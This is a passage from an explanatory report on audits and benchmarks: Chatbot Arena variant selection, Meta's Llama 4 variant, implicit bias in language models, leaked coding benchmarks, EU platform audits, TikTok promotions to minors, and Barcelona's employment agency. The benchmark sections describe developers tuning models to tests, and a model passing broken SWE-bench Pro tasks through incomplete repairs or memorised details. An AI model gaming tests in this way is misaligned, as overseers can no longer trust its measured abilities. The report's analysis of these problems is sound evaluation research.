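Some companies can also collect far more Arena questions than others, since entering more models brings in more questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9% between them.

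### Publishing the best of many variants

Entering many models also helps a company by chance. Chatbot Arena turns votes into a score on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Like a poll, the score has a sampling error, and for evenly matched models its standard error is about

347 ÷ √(number of votes),

or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

Suppose a company enters 10 variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. After 3,000 votes each, their measured scores would typically range from about 1,190 to 1,210. If the company publishes only the highest score, its model appears to be 10 points better than it is. A rival that enters a single, equally good model would score 1,200 on average.

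In practice the variants differ, so picking the best score also tends to pick a better model. The table shows how far, on average, the best score exceeds the average variant's true score when each variant receives 3,000 votes. The last two columns assume that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative figure from Singh and colleagues.

| Variants entered | Equal variants: gain from luck | Different variants: real gain | Different variants: gain from luck |
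|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

When the variants differ this much, most of the gain reflects a real preference among Arena users for the chosen variant. New votes will remove only the part due to luck. The company has still selected the variant for one audience's taste, and it may be no better at anything else.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

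Singh and colleagues found that companies were testing many variants in this way. Their study drew on about two million votes and covered 243 models from 42 developers. To count unreleased variants, they repeatedly asked the Arena's anonymous models who had trained them. Between January and March 2025 they found 27 from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate, because a model can name the wrong developer. LMArena published scores only for models that the public could use, so a company could keep the scores of its weaker variants hidden by not releasing them.

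Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. This let them enter the same model twice as an experiment, without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't suggest any difference in quality. But a company that publishes only its best score would still benefit from such chance differences, since people usually quote a model's rank without its margin of error. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

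The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. In one summary, Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing 10 variants at about 100 points, but elsewhere they describe a simulation in which testing 20 variants adds about 50. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily, and puts the true effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. These estimates measure different things, since LMArena's is close to the table's figure for luck alone, while Singh and colleagues' simulation also includes the real differences between variants.

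LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a fair defense of the real gain if every company has the same chance. LMArena says that it lets any developer enter as many variants as its system can handle, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It also says that it tested nine variants for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew they could enter several at once.

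Part of the dispute is about definitions. LMArena puts the share of open models at 40.9% and accuses Singh and colleagues of putting it at 8.8%. The researchers' figure is 8.9%, and it covers only fully open-source models. They separately count models whose weights anyone can download, at 29.7%, and the two together come to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a company can test at once. LMArena instead promised to state that everyone may test several variants. If a company had tested more than 10 at once, LMArena would also mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. If the old votes still counted, the new ones would roughly halve any gain from luck, because Chatbot Arena announced such models after about 2,000 votes.

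The ranking also mixes results from different periods. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so an old model's score may reflect a different mix of questions than a newer model's.

### The Llama 4 variant

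Meta's 27 variants appeared shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta announced an Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version ranked second. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

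LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The model's answers were longer than usual, with heavy formatting and many emoticons. It fell to fifth place when LMArena adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, so style explains part of its success. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized, and announced that it was updating its own rules.

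Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets. His denial does not address the accusation that Meta tuned a model to please voters, which a developer can do without seeing any test items in advance. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, adds that LeCun had almost no involvement in the company's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this firsthand.

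LMArena did not publish scores for unreleased models, so the public cannot compare the experimental version with the 27 variants that Singh and colleagues found. Anyone who chose Maverick for its rank got a different model from the one that was ranked. NIST's face recognition tests allow a similar mismatch, because vendors may submit prototypes.

### Bias that direct questions miss

Tests for bias are closer to audits, and a developer can fit a model to these too. In the simplest kind, the tester asks the model directly about a stereotype, such as whether women are worse at science. Developers train chatbots to answer such questions well. In an indirect test, the tester gives the model two cases that differ only in a sign of the person's group and compares what it does.

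Hofmann and co-authors published an indirect test of bias in 2024. They showed language models text in African American English and in standard American English, then asked the models about the writer. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Yet the same models could be quite positive about Black people when asked directly. Training on human feedback had improved these direct answers but done little about the bias against the dialect. In 2025, Bai and co-authors similarly reported that models that did well on direct tests of bias still paired words with social groups in stereotyped ways and made small decisions that reflected those stereotypes.

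Those studies used models that are now old. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on everyday decisions, such as whether to treat a child's fever at home or call a nurse. It compared groups of fictional people that differed by race, gender identity or political views. A language model generated 20 people for each group, and GPT-5.4 then made a choice while playing each of them. The researchers measured the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose a given option.

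They found statistically significant gaps in 506 decisions, across all 17 areas of daily life they examined. Only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. Non-binary characters tended to choose whatever gave them more privacy. In nearly half of the decisions, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice.

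These results don't show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. They started with 804 combinations of an activity and a trait, and when a scenario produced no gap, they could have the model write up to three more. If there had been no bias, four tries per combination at the usual 5% significance level would have produced up to about 150 findings. The researchers found 506, so chance cannot explain most of them.

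The pattern also recurred in other companies' models. When Alexander and colleagues repeated 306 of the decisions with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in a similar order more than 90% of the time. But the repeat used the same scenarios and characters. If the model that invented the non-binary characters had made them shy, any other model playing them faithfully would also seek privacy. That would still be a stereotype, but it would come from how the characters were written, not from how the models made decisions for them. The study also had models play members of a group, while a deployed assistant would more often act for a user whose group it has to guess. It also did not ask these models direct questions, so the evidence that models do better on direct tests still comes from earlier work.

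An auditor who finds hundreds of such gaps has to decide which ones to investigate. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 Americans pairs of cases and asked which case in each pair deserved review more. Participants favored cases with high stakes and cases where a whole group had acted alike. The size of the gap mattered only for political views. Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority. Some participants dismissed a gap because it matched a stereotype they believed, so an auditor who relies on the public's choices can overlook a harm because it is familiar.

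### Private, fresh and retired tests

Testers have replaced benchmarks compromised by leaks. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The initial 23.3% does not show how much leaks had inflated scores on the old benchmark, because the new tasks were also harder.

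On July 8 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests that checked too little, so it could have passed them with an incomplete repair. To pass others, it must have guessed or memorized details the task did not give. OpenAI had found some signs of leaked answers in SWE-bench Pro, but far fewer than in its predecessor.

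Another response is to keep some test questions private, as NIST does with its photographs. This is harder with language models because testers usually reach them through the developer's online service, so they have to send every question to the company.

A test made of unsolved problems has no answers to leak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom assembled 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and for which a computer can check any proof. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 3%, the equivalent of two problems. Because these problems are both new and much harder, the low score doesn't show that the model's high scores elsewhere come from tuning. To detect tuning, a tester needs unseen items that are about as hard as the familiar ones.

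### Capable models and tuned ones

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that the results no longer separate them. Models may reach such scores by mastering the task or by being tuned to the test, and the score alone is not enough to determine which. Testing on unseen items of the same difficulty can help, because a model that has memorized answers should do worse on them than on the benchmark, rather than about as well.

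FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, allows this comparison because OpenAI, which paid for it, has many of the solutions, while the research organization Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 20 withheld problems in the hardest tier, the test could have missed a moderate advantage, but the results give no reason to think that the model had merely learned the answers.

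Results from an older model, GPT-5 Pro, support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, over several attempts it solved eight problems in the hardest tier, five of which were withheld. If access to solutions had made no difference, one would expect three or four of the eight to be withheld problems.

Even on unpublished items, a score depends on how the tester runs the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that the organization does not publish in full. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its earlier reasoning. The benchmark therefore seems to have room left to measure progress under the first setup but almost none under the second.

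## Audits with a wide remit: European platforms and a public employment agency

New York's law limits an audit to one formula and a short list of groups. The European Union's Digital Services Act instead makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly audit of almost everything the Act requires of them. An audit can also be broad by covering all the people and software that shape a decision, as a 2026 audit of Barcelona's public employment agency did.

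### What a platform's yearly audit covers

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services include Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Booking.com. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the group in August 2026.

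Zornetta (2026) describes the audit rules in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. Auditors check whether the company meets every obligation in the Act's third chapter, including those on clear terms and conditions, complaint handling, advertising, the protection of minors and recommender systems (the software that picks what each user sees). They also check whether it follows any voluntary codes of conduct it has signed. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it access to data, staff and premises.

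The auditor rates each obligation "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Each rating requires "reasonable" assurance, which the rules define as a high but not absolute level of certainty. A single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to respond in writing, and may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and proposes another remedy.

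The rules do not specify how to test compliance with most obligations or what counts as good enough. Large audit firms objected when the Commission consulted them. They argued that if auditors had to invent the criteria, the results would be harder to compare and the auditors' independence might suffer.

### What the reports conclude

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round of audits. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it audits platforms itself, including TikTok. Auditors rated 79% of obligations positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% a year earlier.

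Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, mostly because there are so many obligations. If an auditor checks 50 obligations and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative rating, the chance of getting no negative ratings is 0.94⁵⁰, or less than 5%. The overall opinion therefore hardly distinguishes a company that answers some complaints late from one that fails to protect children.

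The improvement between the two rounds is also uncertain. The three percentages exclude ratings that auditors withheld, so the figures look better when a negative rating becomes a withheld one. That happened at X, formerly Twitter, after it changed auditors. Four of the services were also new to the audits.

Companies did worst at promptly telling people what they had decided about reported content and how to appeal, and 43% were rated negative on this. No service received a negative rating on recommender systems, whereas 13% to 25% had a year earlier, depending on the provision.

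### How auditors tested the algorithms

A good rating on recommender systems may mean only that the company has described its system and offers users some settings. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how first-round auditors tested the same obligations at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One obligation is to let users influence their recommendations. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, while at Facebook and Instagram it checked that the settings existed and were easy to find. KPMG wrote that it could not establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the recommender.

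TikTok received a negative rating from the auditor that was most open about the limits of its test, and the other platforms passed. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of which platform's settings worked best. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe more thorough tests.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's report on YouTube disclaims any "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. In its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied its test criteria from the Digital Services Act or used Meta's own definitions of terms such as "promptly".

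This can hide a fault that an ordinary user would notice. The Act requires large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to infer someone's interests or other traits. Campaigners had complained that users had to keep selecting this option because Facebook and Instagram did not save their choice. EY did not mention the problem, and Holznagel thinks this is because EY had never worked out what a genuine choice would require.

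The breadth of these audits only partly explains why their tests were so shallow. FTI Consulting, a smaller rival of the big accounting firms, had to cover the same obligations when it audited X but went further. It ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions, and reported that X could not provide a risk assessment that the company said it had done.

Broad audits also reveal things that no outsider could measure. Readers of the Facebook report learned that the company starts suspending people who post illegal content once they have seven violations in a year, and that the first suspension lasts 24 hours.

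### The auditors' and platforms' side

Under its contract with Meta, EY will not give legal interpretations. This is defensible, since an accounting firm has no authority to decide what "promptly" means and two firms might decide differently. But Holznagel argues that nobody can assess compliance with a law without interpreting it, and that some disagreement between auditors would be useful. The rules also require auditors to test an algorithm only when they have "reasonable doubts", though Holznagel thinks there is ample public evidence to raise them.

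Auditors also left out obligations that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) explains that an industry group recommends these omissions because the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The audits therefore omit some of the obligations that companies are most likely to have broken.

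FTI did not follow this advice at X and rated X's management of risks to society negative. X declined to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the investigation was still open, that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation. Because of the switch, no auditor followed up FTI's criticisms. The switch does not prove that X was looking for a milder auditor, since companies may change auditors and some other EU rules require them to.

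Pornhub has also resisted an auditor's criticism. The auditor, FTI, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). The company still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that doing so would push people toward less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

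More specific standards may help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes as non-binding but detailed. For example, platforms should turn off location tracking and microphone access by default. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own procedures with these guidelines, which they had not done the year before. This shows that companies pay attention to a detailed standard, but it does not show that children are safer.

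### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The Act bars platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. In the 2025 audits, 85% of ratings on this rule were positive, and several platforms had stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether. But the Act counts something as an advertisement only if the platform receives payment specifically for promoting it. If a cosmetics brand pays an influencer to praise a lipstick and pays TikTok nothing, the video is not an advertisement under this definition.

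Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested what happens on both sides of that line. In December 2025 they ran pairs of automated TikTok accounts that appeared to be in Germany. One account in each pair gave an age of 16 or 17 and the other an age of 20 or 21. Both had the same gender and the same interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. (The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify.)

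The accounts spent a day searching for videos on their topic, then an hour a day for 10 days on TikTok's main feed. They watched, liked and saved videos that matched their topic and skipped the rest. An AI model then sorted the 7,095 videos they saw and identified 1,346 promotions, including formal ads, which TikTok is paid to show, and other promotions by brands and influencers.

Some beauty promotions would reach a teenager whatever her interests, so the researchers subtracted a baseline. For the younger beauty account, 136 of 148 promotions outside the legal definition (91.9%) were about beauty. The other two minors' accounts, which served as the baseline, saw 89 such promotions, of which five (5.6%) were about beauty. The researchers call the difference of 86.3 percentage points the profiling effect.

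| Account | Formal ads seen | Profiling effect (points) | Other promotions seen | Profiling effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 21 | −24 | 148 | 86 |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | 16 | 240 | 60 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 | None to measure | 45 | 84 |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | 10 | 233 | 67 |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | 33 | 44 | 93 |
| Gaming, adult | 208 | 14 | 93 | 87 |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban for formal ads. TikTok showed minors far fewer of these ads than adults (28 compared with 515), but the evidence that those 28 involved no profiling is weaker. Three of the seven ads shown to the younger gaming account were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. This difference is statistically significant in the researchers' test, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.08. Seven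 ads are too few to establish whether TikTok used profiling.

The result for other promotions is much clearer, because the effects are large for all three minors. Misclassification may have inflated them, since the model could have labeled an enthusiastic makeup tutorial as a paid promotion, and a beauty account's ordinary videos are mostly about beauty too. But two researchers who checked 113 videos by hand agreed with the model about 90% of the time, so such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 points.

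TikTok complied only within the measured category, which in the terms used for overfitted fixes is a real improvement that stayed within the scope. Nobody ran the same test before the ban, so the study does not show whether the ban made anything worse, for example by pushing advertisers toward influencers. The promotions shown to adults also matched their interests closely, which suggests that TikTok's recommender selects influencers' promotions by topic, like any other video, for users of any age. It would help to know whether ordinary videos matched each account's interest as often. If they did, the promotions received no special targeting, although they would still reach minors through profiling.

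Only 14 of the 237 promotions outside the definition carried a label, so minors also had little warning that they were watching promotions. The Act requires TikTok to provide a labelling tool, but does not directly oblige it to label a video when the creator fails to. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that audit reports on eight platforms varied considerably in how they documented compliance with this labelling rule.

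Yearly audits of every obligation would not find this problem, because each audit would use the Act's definition of an advertisement. Other EU law bans hidden marketing but, according to Solarova and colleagues, does not specifically require platforms to stop targeting it at minors. They recommend defining advertising by its commercial purpose instead of by who pays the platform. The Commission has asked for evidence for its evaluation of the Act in a notice titled *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, which is an opportunity to propose this change.

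### Following job seekers through an employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the service from end to end, examining the human stages of each decision as well as the software.

The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords, then searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. TalentClue returns a set of profiles, and the analyst chooses a shortlist from them. The employer then interviews candidates and hires.

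The agency provided records of about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates were less equal:

| Type of vacancy or candidate | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
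| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

The agency also matched women to vacancies that paid on average €1,147 a year less than those it matched to men. The gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors, so women's concentration in low-paid sectors does not fully explain it. People aged 55 and over were absent from the records, though they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them from the data.

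The significance tests treat each pairing as independent, but one person can appear in many pairings, so the figures are less certain than half a million records would suggest. The salary results also seem to cover only some of the pairings, because men's shortlisting rate was 11.89% overall but no higher than 9.45% in any salary band. The records contain nothing on skills or experience, so the audit cannot show whether equally qualified men and women had different chances.

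### What would a test of the model have missed?

The evidence does not quite support Galdón-Clavell's argument that an audit limited to the model's output, such as New York requires, would have passed this system. Her comparison is with the overall share of women among people hired, which depends on employers as well as software. That figure may also be incomplete, because the agency does not systematically collect hiring results. Applying New York's formula to the people the tool selected might have revealed part of the gap. Nobody could test TalentClue's matching directly, because the vendor did not disclose how it worked.

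Still, a test of the model would miss some of the problems. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody records when they do. A fair ranking would not help a woman whom an analyst had already filtered out. Testing the model on registered candidates would not reveal that older people were missing from the register. The salary gap also depends on which vacancies employers submit and which keywords analysts choose.

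The five years of data show a change that an audit of a single year would miss. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would have shrunk the gap even if women's relative chances had stayed the same. But assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so women's relative chances improved too, though the audit could not determine why.

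Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring between audits. She works for Eticas.ai, an auditing company that could benefit from such work, but these results are a good reason to consider her recommendation.

### Depth, access and the chance of a repair

The platform audits cover dozens of obligations, but many of their tests of algorithms examine only documents and settings. The Barcelona audit covered only bias, because its funding excluded other subjects, but it examined bias at seven stages. Audits like Barcelona's are still unusual. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 works on auditing how the parts of an AI system fit together and found that nearly two thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one. It cites an earlier count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the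 full system.

Testing one question thoroughly takes a lot of work. The six TikTok accounts spent 60 hours on the main feed to test one rule on one platform in one country. The same test in all 27 EU countries would take 1,620 hours. Software can watch the feed, but the researchers also had to monitor the accounts continuously and check the classifications. A platform's auditor would have to test only a few obligations this thoroughly or charge the platform much more.

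Each kind of broad audit also needs different access. A platform's auditor has a legal right to internal data. The TikTok researchers had only test accounts, but they were free to look beyond the Act's definition of an advertisement. The Barcelona audit had a wide boundary, so the auditor needed information from several organizations. The agency cooperated, but it had not recorded its analysts' keywords and could not supply the vendor's matching method.

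The platform audits have the strongest legal backing, because companies must respond to them and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It has fined X €120 million and AliExpress €550 million for breaches of the Act, and in November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding against TikTok (European Commission, 2026). But Albert points out that the Commission bases such decisions on its own legal findings, so the fines are not evidence that the audits work.

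In Barcelona, no single organization was clearly responsible for fixing the gaps. The employers, the analysts and TalentClue may all have contributed to them, and the audit could not separate their effects, so each could plausibly blame the others. After *Gender Shades*, by contrast, IBM, Microsoft and Face++ each had their own product to fix. The Barcelona data were also nearly four years old when the audit came out, so the agency could reply that its service had changed.

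## What the cases have in common, and how to choose a scope

The last column of this table gives the kind of overfitted fix, if any, that the evidence supports in each case.

| Case | Measure | What improved | What did not | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial face analysis | Errors in guessing gender, by gender and skin type | Gaps at all three named companies | Age estimation at two audited companies | Probably an improvement within the scope, but nobody measured age beforehand |
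| Face recognition vendors | Errors in matching faces | Overall accuracy | Large gaps in false positives at some vendors | None shown |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | Wrong flags by nationality | Balance in testing | Wrong flags for parents; balance in the live pilot | Improvement at parents' expense |
| Laboratory repairs | Bias on one attribute or at one hospital | The target, in many experiments | Other attributes and hospitals, in some experiments | Within the scope or at others' expense, depending on the method |
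| Meta's housing ads | Share of impressions by sex and race | Balance by race | Reach and cost; job and credit ads | Improvement at the expense of reach |
| New York's hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and race | Unknown | Unknown for age and disability, which the audits omit | None shown |
| Language models | Scores on public tests | Scores | The scores' value as a guide to ability | Learned test items, on one programming benchmark |
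| TikTok's ads to minors | Profiling in formal ads | Few formal ads reached minors | Targeting of influencers' promotions | Compliance within the scope, with no earlier measurement |
| Barcelona's employment agency | Gaps at each stage of selection | Women's relative chances, before the audit | Gaps by salary and age | None shown |

The best evidence that a repair harmed something outside its scope comes from Amsterdam, the laboratory experiments and Meta. In all three, someone compared the system with and without the repair on a group or metric that the repair did not target. Nobody has made that comparison for commercial face analysis or hiring tools, so the lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that their repairs were harmless.

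### When tasks compete for effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test. In a more literal case of overfitting, which the paper also mentions, a South Carolina teacher was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a statewide test.

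In an audit, a company takes the worker's place, and bad publicity or a legal penalty takes the place of pay. Suppose a company divides its engineers between gender classification, which auditors test, and age estimation, which they do not. Without an audit it would put four engineers on each. Let the cost of assigning g engineers to gender and a engineers to age be

cost = ½g² + ½a² + k × g × a.

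The number k describes how the tasks interact. It is positive if work on one task makes work on the other more expensive, perhaps because both need the same few specialists. It is negative if work on one makes the other cheaper, perhaps because both can use the same new photographs. The audit adds a reward of p for each engineer on gender. If the company's other benefits per engineer stay the same, its most profitable response is

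change in g = p / (1 − k²)
change in a = −k × p / (1 − k²).

With p = 3, the staffing changes as follows:

| How the tasks interact | k | Engineers on gender | Engineers on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 4 → 8 | 4 → 2 |
| They are independent | 0 | 4 → 7 | 4 → 4 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 4 → 8 | 4 → 6 |

The same audit can therefore take engineers away from the untested task or add them to it.

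Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strongly to reward the measured task when nobody can measure the other. If the audit measures gender classification without error, their formula reduces in this example to

best p = public value of work on gender − k × public value of work on age.

Suppose another engineer's work on gender is worth 3 to the public and their work on age is worth 4. The best reward for work on gender is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 if the tasks compete, and 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 if they help each other. If the tasks compete and work on age is instead worth 6 or more, the auditor should not reward work on gender.

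Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward a builder for finishing on time, even though the completion date is easy to check. A builder in a hurry may skimp on courtesy and attention to detail, which are harder to measure. They prove that if a worker can shift effort freely between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage.

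It is unclear whether k is usually positive or negative for AI companies. Microsoft's new photographs covered age as well as skin tone and gender, which suggests some shared benefit. One laboratory repair aimed at gender bias also improved scores on race and religion. None of the cases shows a company moving engineers away from an untested task. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could likewise assign a separate team to untested groups, though managers might still cut that team's budget.

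The model explains neglect better than it explains damage caused by a repair. Amsterdam's repair hurt parents because it changed a score that all applicants shared, not because the data scientists stopped working on fairness for parents. They had never started that work.

### Fair averages and unfair combinations

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, gave the name "fairness gerrymandering" to unfairness that shows up only in intersectional subgroups, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. Imagine a population of blue and green people, half of them men and half women, and a classifier that accepts all blue men and green women and nobody else:

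| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Green | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both colors | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit can find equal acceptance rates for men and women, and for blue and green people, even if every blue woman and green man is rejected. Meta's settlement has the same weakness, because it measures sex and race separately.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on four sets of records about crime in US communities, law students, school students and adults' incomes. They used one method that equalized false positive rates for each attribute separately and another that also looked for unfair treatment of subgroups. The first method left much more unfairness between subgroups on three of the datasets,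 but did about as well as the second on the law students' records.

On every dataset except the school students', repairing unfairness on single attributes also reduced it for subgroups, though by less. The datasets were small, with 396 to 2,053 records each, and the researchers measured fairness on the same records they used for training. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, credits Kearns and colleagues with showing that subgroup unfairness is pervasive even after reweighting and other common repairs. That claim goes further than the 2018 experiments, which tested only one method of equalizing single attributes.

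The method that protects subgroups alternates between two programs. One searches for the subgroup that the classifier treats most unfairly, and the other retrains the classifier to treat that subgroup better. On the crime data, the classifier initially had more false positives for mostly white communities. By the seventh round it had more for mostly Black communities, so a company that stopped there would only have moved the harm. By the 13th round the bias had reversed again. The swings then became smaller, and after about 1,300 rounds the largest unfairness had fallen to a tenth of its original level.

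Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes unmanageable, because ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024 combinations. An auditor also can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because the people whom a classifier got wrong are themselves a group, with an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore search only groups that a simple rule can define in advance from people's protected attributes. They prove that even this search can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, but ordinary machine learning methods often do it well enough. These methods may miss the worst-treated group, so a clean result does not prove that the classifier is fair.

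Their measure of unfairness also multiplies a group's gap by the group's share of the population, so a 50-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a 5-point gap for 10%. An auditor concerned about small minorities should report the unweighted gap too.

### How a reused test leaks

A vendor can fit a secret test without seeing any of its items if the tester keeps reporting scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They created 20,000 records, split evenly into a training set and a test set. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen at random from two options, so no method could truly predict the labels more than half the time. A simulated analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined them into a classifier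 that was over 63% accurate on the test set.

The error comes from adding up many small coincidences. By chance, each chosen attribute leaned toward the correct label in the test set by about 0.015 standard deviations. Across 500 attributes, the total lean is about 7.6, and the random variation is √500, about 22. That is enough to get the right answer about 63% of the time in that test set, but the lean does not exist in new data.

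A vendor that submits many versions of a product and keeps whatever raises the score is doing something similar. The danger is smaller in practice than this example suggests, since the study of Kaggle competitions found little overfitting of this kind. NIST's limit of one submission every four months also restricts how quickly a vendor can do this.

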